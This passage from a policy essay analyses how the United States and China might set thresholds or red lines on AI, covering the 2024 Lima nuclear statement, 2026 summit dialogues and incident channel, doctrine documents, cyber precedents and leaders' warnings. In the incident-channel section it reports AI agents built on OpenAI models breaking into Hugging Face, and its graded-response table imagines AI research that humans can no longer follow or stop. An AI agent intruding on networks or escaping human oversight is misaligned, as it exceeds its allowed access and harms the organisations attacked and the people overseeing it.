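| American technology controls | Biden defends them as necessary for national security | Xi objects to "small yard, high fence" controls |
| Red lines | None | Xi names four: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development |

The two governments' sentences on AI match so closely that officials probably agreed on the wording in advance. But neither president signed anything, and the governments created no body to interpret the understanding. Either government could abandon it just by no longer repeating the sentence.

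With Xi's fourth red line, China had already publicly declared a limit that has some bearing on AI, since Beijing regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold back China's development. But the line concerns what the United States may withhold from China, not what the United States may build, and Xi did not say what would follow if Washington crossed it.

The leaders' nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is less than many summaries suggest. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is more than either government claimed. Command and control also includes the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the software that combines their data, and the links that carry orders to the missile crews. The American pledge of 2022 was broader than the leaders' sentence because it also covered actions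 critical to informing the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A Soviet false alarm shows why the difference matters. In September 1983, a new satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction. He had no authority to order a launch. His job was to assess the information sent to those who did. A state could give that job to an AI system and still keep the Lima promise, as long as a human leader gave the final order. That leader might have only minutes to question an assessment that the system reported with high confidence.

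### Why this agreement was possible

Neither side had to give up a weapon, a research programme or a technological lead. Neither had to admit inspectors, which would have been hard to arrange because no government is likely to show a rival how it would launch its missiles. The sentence carried no threat, so nobody had to decide what would count as a violation.

A limit on letting machines decide on nuclear launches is easier to keep than one on AI development. Suppose the danger of an accidental war outweighs any gain in speed, so that a state would be worse off letting a machine decide, whatever its rival does. Each state would then keep its promise even if nobody were watching.

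Suppose a state gains 40 if it runs an intelligence recursion while its rival holds back, and loses 50 if it holds back while its rival goes ahead. If both go ahead, each loses 20, and if both hold back, each gets 0. Each state is better off going ahead whatever its rival does, because it gets 40 rather than 0 if the rival holds back and −20 rather than −50 if the rival goes ahead. So both go ahead and each lose 20, although both would have preferred 0.

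A joint statement does not change those sums. An agreement to hold back would need a penalty P for cheating, and if the other side has a chance q of detecting it, cheating stops paying only when

qP > 40

If the chance of detection were one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 160. That could require sanctions or sabotage on a scale that the two governments have not publicly discussed with each other.

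This problem also applies, to some extent, to the launch decision. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a system that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one, known as Perimeter, though by most accounts it passed the decision to a crew in a bunker rather than to a computer. China could feel a similar temptation because its arsenal is smaller than the American or Russian one. The Lima statement may therefore have been worth a little more than its critics allow, since it put on record a limit that both sides found easy to accept in 2024 but might not find so easy to accept later.

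### The General Assembly takes up the question

Other governments tried to widen the rule through the UN General Assembly, which in late 2025 adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Well over a hundred countries voted for it. The United States and Russia were among the fewer than ten that voted against it, although the United States had made its own promise on nearly the same subject in 2022.

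The resolution's scope probably explains part of this. Nuclear powers already automate much of their warning and communications equipment, and a resolution on the whole system invites questions about all of it. They also dislike letting states without nuclear weapons set rules for those that have them. The vote suggests that a nuclear power may stop supporting an AI limit that its leader has endorsed in principle once other states write it into a text. A General Assembly resolution does not bind states, and it could serve as a deterrence declaration, even in the broad sense, only if the nuclear powers accepted it.

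### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject because of Anthropic's model Mythos. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to China in May. One senior official said the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it had with China in other sensitive areas, but that its form and level of formality were undecided. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks on AI governance, because they viewed AI as a winner-take-all race.

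The visit lasted from 13 to 15 May. The following week China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the presidents' discussion of AI as constructive. Neither that discussion nor the planned dialogue amounted to a limit on AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai concluded that the meeting had helped to put AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

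In their May readouts, both governments adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations found that the White House used it as a label for practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. She called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Two governments that agreed on "human control" of AI could easily interpret that phrase differently too.

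Xi visited Washington in late September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a separate channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes news of the channel to both governments, which makes it better supported than a claim by one side. It also reports their plan to speed up work on military crisis communications.

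The two governments differ over whether they agreed on a name for the dialogue. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A journalist asked China's foreign ministry about this on 26 September. In Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson replies that China takes the American position seriously and respects the American wording, without adopting it. Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. This disagreement is a reason to treat American accounts of Chinese commitments with some caution.

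Xi and Trump also had different aims. According to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* (2026), Xi said that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology "under human control", while Trump signalled that he did not want to slow its development.

### An incident channel without defined incidents

The communication channel for AI incidents is the most practical result of 2026, but the two governments announced it before settling how it would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share.

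Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two suggestions would cover different incidents. When agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, the intrusion would have met Triolo's trigger if the victim had been a Chinese company, but it might not have met Chan's unless it did serious damage.

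The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war was more exact, and officers on both sides could tell what it required. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also had to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, and to give notice of planned missile launches beyond its own territory toward the other. An equivalent rule for AI would need to define a "serious" intrusion and specify how sure a company must be that its own agent was responsible and how many hours it has to report.

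If the two governments reach that point, their notification rule could become the first AI threshold that both have accepted. Crossing it would lead to a telephone call, which is far from deterrence but would help with a problem that any deterrent faces. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. A prompt and believable warning could stop a government from retaliating against an accident. But an attacker could call a deliberate intrusion an accident, so the victim would want technical evidence as well as an apology.

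A private channel might also make a public declaration less likely. Either government could use it to tell the other that it would respond to a certain project, without damaging its reputation if it later backed down or starting an argument at home. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

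### Shenzhen and the two kinds of guardrails

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russian state media, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. He also said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. This agenda provides for sharing methods but does not limit what either country may develop.

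Relations worsened over the next few days. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At a press briefing the same day, a journalist asked about a reported AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied with a warning against closed and exclusive groups in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). China would probably raise the same objection to a limit that Washington first agreed with its allies.

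Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he said they had not gone into definitions. He had told the APEC leaders that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Back in Washington the next day, he spoke of "joint guardrails".

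Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview on 20 November, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, gives the main passages. He described at least two different rules. He began with "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a target or software directing an air defence battery. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human. The narrower rule would allow a commander to approve an offensive and leave thousands of individual strikes to machines.

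Both countries would have to give something up under the broad rule. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand American military AI and drones. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. Governments with those ambitions are more likely to mean the narrow rule. Bessent himself said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must stay ahead. This fits the pattern of Lima, where the limit was acceptable because it did not restrict the AI race.

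According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would operate or be monitored. The Chinese readout offers only partial support. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He says nothing about military decisions, and the text does not mention guardrails. It also presents the point as Xi's own view, whereas the Lima readouts presented theirs as affirmed by both leaders. Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's version since.

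Bessent may still be right, since Xi endorses the principle of human control and may well have agreed at the meeting that it should apply to armies. But the Shenzhen understanding, though broader, is weaker than the one from Lima, because China repeated the Lima sentence in its own readout but has left it to an American cabinet member to describe the Shenzhen agreement.

### A joint declaration that left AI out

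Trump and Xi issued a joint statement with Vladimir Putin on 19 November. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date. They also called for UN reform, larger fuel supplies and respect for the immunity of state officials in international courts. The article does not list AI among the statement's subjects and mentions it only in connection with Trump's separate talk with Xi.

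The omission is significant because a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted easily beside the one on nuclear war. China had accepted such a sentence in 2024, as had the United States under Biden. Russia had not joined the Western pledge and opposed the 2025 resolution, so Putin may have been the obstacle, or perhaps nobody proposed the sentence. Either way, the three governments agreed on a declaration and did not use it to address AI. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, so an AI clause would have carried little weight.

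Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. By early December, the public preparations had shown no sign of an AI agreement. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The White House had promised another exchange by that month, which the Korea Times took to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen.

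### Graded responses and the suspicion of a trap

Liu Chong is a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. He has suggested that governments grade changes in risk and match each grade with a level of response, rather than set a single red line. A hypothetical version for the United States and China might look like this.

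| Change in risk | Matching response |
|---|---|
| An AI agent from one country enters a network in the other | The first country notifies the second within a day |
| Such an agent damages a hospital or a power grid | The company shuts down the system, and the two governments examine the logs together |
| A laboratory lets AI systems run most of their own research | Its government explains the safeguards and admits foreign experts |
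| Human researchers can no longer follow or stop that research | The government suspends the project, or the other side takes countermeasures |

A scale like this gives a government options between ignoring a violation and attacking a data centre. It would make the "salami slicing" that Wildeford and Delaney describe harder, because governments would have small responses to small steps. The parties could also put the lower levels into effect while they argued about the top one. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to clarify an escalation ladder, but its rungs are acts of sabotage against a rival, whereas the lower levels here are actions two governments could take together.

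Grading also has drawbacks. The two sides could dispute each boundary, and a laboratory could stay just below one for years. The detection problem that Arnold describes also applies to the upper levels. The top level is still a red line, and the two sides would have to decide whether crossing it leads to a voluntary suspension or a punishment.

Beijing's attitude may limit how far up such a scale the two countries could get. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". The Geneva talks support his account, as do the complaints about chip controls in nearly every round since. The suspicion has some basis, because the United States is proposing limits while also cutting off China's chips. The rules of 16 November, three days before Shenzhen, probably deepened it.

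But Sullivan's claim is too broad if he means all limits. The Lima commitment began as an American, British and French pledge, and China accepted it. Xi has since made human control his own theme. Beijing seems to resist limits that could make its disadvantage permanent. A proposal from a Chinese scholar at a well-connected institute would also arouse less suspicion in Beijing than an American one, at least for the lower grades, which would not require anyone to stop building anything.

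Americans are also suspicious of China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Chinese claims that the country is not interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Los Angeles Times also describes a belief in Washington that China pleads weakness to win concessions, and that earlier deals, on its entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity under Barack Obama, ended up harming American companies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reports that some people in the AI industry cannot believe that China is not pursuing AGI, and wonder whether it has a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

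These suspicions make a limit on the recursion especially hard to agree on. If only American laboratories are close to it, the limit restricts only them for now, and Washington will ask what China is giving up. Beijing can answer that the limit would preserve an American lead. Each government would think it was giving up more than the other. Inspections might ease the fear of a hidden programme, but they would expose the laboratories each country most wants to protect.

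### What the two governments could agree on next

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said at an event reported by VOA that the modest results of September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. If he is right, the next step is probably for them to define which incidents the channel covers, or for China to confirm what Bessent said about military decisions. One sentence in both readouts from Miami would be enough to confirm it. That would be a shared limit on the use of AI and could count as a first declaration in the broad sense, though some would say the first was made in Lima.

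The United States and China could also serve both their interests by jointly declaring that no terrorist group, or no third country, may acquire certain AI systems. According to the September fact sheet, Trump and Xi agreed on a similar limit, that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. Great powers find it easier to state limits for others than for themselves. A statement of this kind about AI would set a threshold and might even threaten a consequence, without restricting American or Chinese laboratories. Other governments would see it as the two leaders protecting their position.

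A joint limit on AI development, with consequences for breaking it, would require far more. The two governments would have to define the threshold, open their data centres to inspection and agree on how to handle chip exports in the meantime. They would also have to accept in writing that either may act against the other, which even close allies rarely do. A serious accident could change their minds, as Mythos did to a smaller extent in the spring of 2026. Without such an accident, a government that wants to threaten a rival over its AI development is more likely to do so alone.

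## Doctrine documents

A government acting alone could put its threshold in a doctrine document, an official strategy or posture paper that sets out how a state would use its power. Such papers already contain thresholds for nuclear and cyber attacks, and foreign governments read them closely. But they take months to write, and many officials can object to a sentence before it is published.

### How a threshold gets into a strategy paper

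In Washington, National Security Council staff or a Pentagon policy office usually writes the first draft of a doctrine document. They send it to every department with a stake in the subject, and most of those departments have some reason to soften a threat. Unresolved disputes go up to deputy secretaries, then to cabinet members and occasionally to the president.

Suppose a draft begins, "If China starts an intelligence recursion, the United States will disable the data centres involved." The State Department removes China's name to protect the AI dialogue. Intelligence officials dislike "starts" because it implies that they can tell when a recursion begins. The Commerce Department worries about American companies doing similar research. Lawyers add a reference to international law, and the Pentagon replaces "will disable" with wording that keeps every option open. The final version might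 read, "The United States reserves the right to respond, by all appropriate means and consistent with international law, to AI developments that gravely endanger its security." Each change is sensible, but a rival can no longer tell what it has to avoid.

Allies can object too. Joe Biden took office favouring a declaration that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons was to deter or answer a nuclear attack. Allies who rely on American protection lobbied against it, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the older formula, under which the United States would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances". An AI threat would worry allies for a different reason. If Washington sabotaged a Chinese project, Beijing might retaliate against American bases in Japan or chip factories in South Korea.

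Drafters can also move a disputed detail into a classified text. The Pentagon sent Congress a classified version of the 2022 review in March of that year and published an unclassified one in October. A review of nuclear guidance now under way is more secretive, though the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, outlined its main ideas at a conference in Omaha in August 2026. According to Newsbomb's Greek summary of a *Washington Times* report, Colby wants to give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war. Mediafax's Romanian summary of an *NBC News* report describes the review as part of a regular process that usually follows a change of president, and mentions objections from members of Congress.

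An AI threshold could follow the same pattern, with a general public statement and the actual triggers in a secret annex. The annex would help American planners, but it could not deter Beijing unless someone told Beijing about it.

### The cyber thresholds of 2011 and 2014

The closest precedent for a new technology is in the *International Strategy for Cyberspace*, which the Obama administration released on 16 May 2011. On page 14, after long passages on free expression, privacy and technical standards, the administration said it would respond to hostile acts in cyberspace, "when warranted", as it would to any other threat to the country. It reserved the right to use diplomatic, informational, military and economic means, and promised to exhaust other options before military force whenever it could. It also warned that "certain hostile acts" could compel action under its military alliances.

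The 2011 International Strategy for Cyberspace did not define a hostile act or explain when a response would be warranted. A foreign government could not tell whether stealing a defence company's files would count, or only blacking out a city, or how certain Washington would need to be about who was responsible. In the same passage, the administration promised that the risks of "attacking or exploiting" American networks would vastly outweigh the benefits, which seems to cover spying as well as sabotage. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people, but the administration announced no retaliation.

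The secretaries of state, commerce and homeland security, the attorney general and the deputy defence secretary joined White House officials to launch the strategy (White House, 2011). They left the military detail to a later Pentagon strategy, according to *White House Launches U.S. International Cyber Strategy*. Two weeks later, an unnamed military official was much more specific in the Wall Street Journal, suggesting that the United States might put a missile down a smokestack in a country that shut down the American power grid. The strategy the Pentagon published that July contained nothing as definite.

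No single attack prompted the American threshold. Malicious software spread through classified military networks in 2008, and in January 2010 Google disclosed a break-in it traced to China. The strategy followed the military infection by about two and a half years and Google's announcement by sixteen months.

NATO took longer, adopting a threshold at its Wales summit in September 2014, more than seven years after attacks disrupted banks and telecommunications in Estonia. Sanger (2014), in *NATO Set to Ratify Pledge on Joint Defense*, connects the policy to those attacks and to similar ones in Georgia in 2008. Russia was the main suspect in both cases. Defence ministers had approved the policy before the summit, according to a ZDNet report that Strategic Study India (2014) reproduced.

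NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* states that cyberattacks "can reach a threshold" that threatens the alliance's security and stability, and that they could do as much harm as a conventional attack. It makes cyber defence part of collective defence, the commitment in Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. But the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when to invoke Article 5 over a cyberattack.

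NATO official Jamie Shea told ZDNet that the alliance did not specify the circumstances, the level of attack or the response. His colleague Sorin Ducaru argued that Article 5 was never meant to have a fixed trigger, according to Breaking Defense (2014). Members had invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the founders had never imagined. International Business Times' *Nato Summit 2014* (2014) reports that another official told reporters in Wales that the ambiguity could itself deter attackers.

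That is a reasonable defence, but the members also had little choice. All 28 had to accept the wording, and all would have to agree again before invoking the article. A witness told Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca) that the allies would not need to name the attacker jointly in public but would still need a consensus to act. The National Interest's *Would NATO Go to War Over a Cyberattack?* criticises the alliance for adopting the principle without deciding what it would do in practice.

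Later attacks showed how much discretion the wording gave governments. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine and did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide, including to large companies in NATO countries. The allies did not invoke Article 5. In 2022 Albania, a NATO member, considered asking them to invoke it after an Iranian attack on its government systems, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead. The threshold may still have deterred worse attacks, but nobody can show that it did.

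NATO widened its threshold in 2021. According to Digital Watch's *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*, the leaders recognised that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities might, in certain circumstances" amount to an armed attack. This addressed salami slicing, because an attacker could no longer assume that many small intrusions would be counted separately. An AI threshold might need a similar clause on cumulative activity.

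The precedent applies much better to attacks that use AI than to the development of AI. Neither the United States nor NATO threatened a country for building cyberweapons, and by most accounts the United States had helped build Stuxnet. Both texts let governments wait for an attack, assess the damage and then decide how to respond. A government that wanted to stop a rival's recursive AI development would have to act before any damage occurred.

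### Russia announced its threshold before publishing it

Russia announced changes to its nuclear doctrine before adopting the latest version. Vladimir Putin described the planned changes at a televised meeting of Russia's Security Council on 25 September 2024 and signed the new document 55 days later, on 19 November.

The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that put the existence of the state in danger. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which clearly refers to Ukraine and its Western suppliers.

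When Putin spoke, Western governments were still debating whether to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, so a speech could influence their decision. By the time he signed the document two months later, Biden had already given permission, and Ukraine fired American missiles at Russia's Bryansk region that same day. Two days later, Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new ballistic missile that carried no nuclear warhead. The phrase "critical threat" was vague enough for Putin to refrain from using nuclear weapons without admitting that he had bluffed.

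### Current American and Chinese documents

The main American and Chinese strategy papers discuss AI, and several contain warnings about other matters, but none specifies a point in a rival's AI development at which the government would respond.

| Document | What it contains on AI | Nearest thing to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A promise of human control over nuclear use | Nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very grave consequences |
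| US National Security Strategy, late 2025 | An aim for American technology and standards to lead the world | Military superiority to deter a conflict over Taiwan |
| US National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | AI as a way to strengthen the arms industry | A defence that would make Chinese aggression in the western Pacific fail |
| US cyber strategy, March 2026 | Protection for American AI and the use of AI agents to defend networks | Responses to hostile hackers that may go beyond cyberspace |
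| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Rapid military adoption | None |
| Executive order on super intelligence, September 2026 | A new official name for AI | None |
| China's national security white paper, May 2025 | AI as both an opportunity and a security risk | Firm warnings about Taiwan and other core interests |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | Calls for prudence and human control in military AI | A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first |

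Some of these texts already cover attacks that use AI. If an AI system disabled the American power grid on a rival's orders, Washington could respond under its existing cyber strategy or, in an extreme case, its existing nuclear policy. Colby's review has left the official conditions for nuclear use unchanged, according to Newsbomb. This coverage of attacks does not extend to training a powerful model in a guarded data centre.

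The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, makes a limit on AI development seem less likely. The Cipher Brief summarises its main message as "speed wins", with moving too slowly now more dangerous than moving imperfectly. The strategy treats China as a competitor to outrun and does not set a point at which Chinese progress would become intolerable. The department has just told its staff to accept more risk, so it would find it awkward to warn about another country's recklessness.

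The September executive order has the most suggestive title but the least strategic content. The full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Donald Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and for now he kept the old legal definition. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including software that recommends films. The US government therefore has no separate official term for the superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and a warning to China about "super intelligence" would, read literally, cover almost every Chinese technology company.

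In the order, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. A definition based on what a system can do might supply wording for a threshold, but it has to reflect the capabilities praised in the order, such as amplifying human ingenuity. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order does not require publication and that only Congress can change the existing statute. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December.

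An earlier order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), covers cyber defence and protecting American AI from theft. A government could base a deterrence threshold on theft, since stealing a model's weights is a definite act by an identifiable group. That threshold would not cover a rival that reached superintelligence through its own research.

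China's arms control paper comes closer to the fear behind MAIM. Since 2021 Beijing has urged states, especially major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and the 2025 paper continues that policy. An American superintelligence that could find every Chinese submarine and missile launcher would presumably give the United States such an advantage. But Beijing does not explain how it would recognise that advantage or respond to it. It presents the principle as one for all countries, so it is closer to a proposed shared prohibition than to a threat.

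### Would doctrine come first?

The case for doctrine is that a threat this serious needs careful wording, and governments put carefully worded policy in strategy papers. A strategy paper would contain the first AI threshold only if officials had a settled view, could describe the threshold, and expected to gain more by publishing it than by keeping quiet.

The US government does not seem to have a settled view of advanced AI. American intelligence agencies wrote in March 2026 that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to lead the world by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. Officials can believe this without believing that superintelligence is near or worth a war. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force only in October, which suggests that he had not yet decided what to do about advanced AI. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026)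 reports that the force is under the director of national intelligence and includes Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If its 120-day deadline runs from the announcement, it should report around the start of February 2027. Congress has separately told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI.

Officials could still publish a doctrine before they agree on the details. The Obama administration did so in 2011, and NATO in 2014, without settling which cyberattacks would justify force. But they did agree that attacks on their networks were hostile. There is no such agreement that automated AI research is hostile, and American companies are pursuing it with the government's encouragement. The Chinese government would also find it difficult to agree on a doctrine, given the doubts about superintelligence that Delaney reports in China.

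Whether officials can describe the threshold depends on what they want to deter. They could quickly write a rule against AI-enabled attacks by copying the cyber texts and judging each attack by its effects. A rule about development would need a different test. Automated research is hard to observe, a limit on computing power goes out of date as methods improve, and "superintelligence" now has an official American meaning that makes it useless as a test. The Cipher Brief quotes Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, who warns that China operates non-public models, so outsiders have limited knowledge of what it can do.

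Drafters could keep the threshold vague, as they did with cyberattacks. They might warn of "AI capabilities that would fundamentally upset the strategic balance" and decide each case when it arose. That wording would be enough to get a text through clearance, but it would deter less well than the cyber version, because a rival that had not attacked anyone might honestly believe it was still below the threshold. Officials could correct the misunderstanding privately, but deterrence would then depend mostly on the private message.

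Doctrine is an attractive compromise for a government that wants to warn a rival at moderate risk to itself. A paragraph in a strategy paper attracts much less attention than a televised ultimatum, so a president who later ignored it would suffer less political damage. Unlike silence, it also gives allies and companies a text to plan around, and legislators something to hold officials to. The *Department of State International Cyberspace Policy Strategy* (2016), for instance, was partly an answer to Congress, which had asked what the government had done to carry out the 2011 strategy.

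The smaller political penalty for backing down also makes the threat less believable. A government can now choose a middle course between publication and silence. It could put the triggers in classified guidance, tell Beijing about them through the new AI channel and give the public only a speech, much as Colby did with nuclear weapons. That would avoid a public argument about American laboratories. On present evidence, this looks more attractive to Washington than a published limit on AI development, although a published warning about AI-enabled attacks would have few drawbacks for it.

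Even a government that wants to put a threshold in a doctrine document might announce it elsewhere first. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said in January 2010 that countries behind cyberattacks should face consequences, nearly sixteen months before the United States published its International Strategy for Cyberspace. Putin announced the 2024 changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine before he signed them. China's white papers mostly collect positions that its leaders and diplomats have already taken, including the 1964 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

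The delays are also long for a field as fast-moving as AI. If a written threshold followed the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as quickly as the American cyber strategy followed Google's disclosure, it would appear in November 2027. At the pace NATO kept after Estonia, it would appear in late 2033. A strategy office might work faster after a worse incident, but a president could respond on camera the same day.

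## Leaders' speeches and remarks

A leader can warn a rival in a speech or remark without going through a drafting committee. Kennedy, Carter, Obama and Netanyahu each gave such a warning about a weapon or a region. The results depended a good deal on where they spoke and how carefully they had chosen their words.

### What each setting allows

A prepared address to the nation or the legislature commits a state more than any other kind of speech. Advisers have debated the text, so it can be exact, and legislators can fund the forces that the threat requires. A speech to an international body can be just as exact, but foreign delegates cannot fund those forces, and the UN Charter bans threats of force. *Crossing the Red Line* (Robinson, Diehl and Pack, 2014) argues that such rules make red lines of questionable strategic value, because they limit how a state may draw a line and what it may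 do when a rival crosses it. A threat to bomb a data centre that has not been used in an attack would violate that ban, so a speaker at the UN has a reason to imply the threat rather than state it.

At a press conference, the leader answers from memory, often on a subject he did not choose. The answer is rarely precise, yet reporters will repeat it for years. Aides can issue a clarification the next day, but this makes the leader look careless.

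A social media post is shorter still and usually commits a state least. In January 2017 Donald Trump, then president-elect, posted that a North Korean nuclear weapon able to reach the United States "won't happen". North Korea tested missiles with the necessary range that July and November, and the United States did not attack. An article in War on the Rocks called his administration's line on North Korea constantly shifting and imprecise. It also noted that senior Pentagon officials had said at least four times by 2015 that North Korea could already put a nuclear warhead on a missile that could hit American territory. If they were right, North Korea already had the capability when Trump posted that it would not happen.

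A threshold can also emerge from many remarks. American policy on Iran was classified in early 2012, so Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, inferred the Obama administration's red lines from officials' public statements, including at press conferences. If an AI threshold emerged this way, historians could disagree about which remark was the first declaration.

### Kennedy on Cuba and Carter on the Gulf

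On 4 September 1962, John F. Kennedy's press secretary read out a statement about the Soviet arms arriving in Cuba. In it, Kennedy said there was no evidence of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles", but that "the gravest issues would arise" if that changed. At a news conference nine days later, he promised to do "whatever must be done" if Cuba became a significant offensive base for the Soviet Union.

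President Kennedy's September 1962 warnings against Soviet missiles in Cuba came too late. Nikita Khrushchev had decided in the spring to send nuclear missiles, ships had been carrying equipment since July, and the first missiles landed that September. Moscow said publicly that the arms were defensive and kept shipping them. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen later said that the president had drawn the line at a step he thought the Soviets would not take, so the warnings seemed to carry little risk when he gave them. On 16 October, after a spy plane had photographed the missile sites, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that he didn't care, but that having said the opposite he could not now do nothing.

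Kennedy's September warning had failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. In a televised address on 22 October, he demanded their removal, announced a naval blockade, and said he would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba as a Soviet attack on the United States. Six days later, with the blockade in place, Khrushchev agreed to remove them in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

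A government worried about a rival's AI could easily repeat the September mistake of warning too late. It is most likely to speak up when its spies first report something alarming, and by then the rival may have committed its money and prestige.

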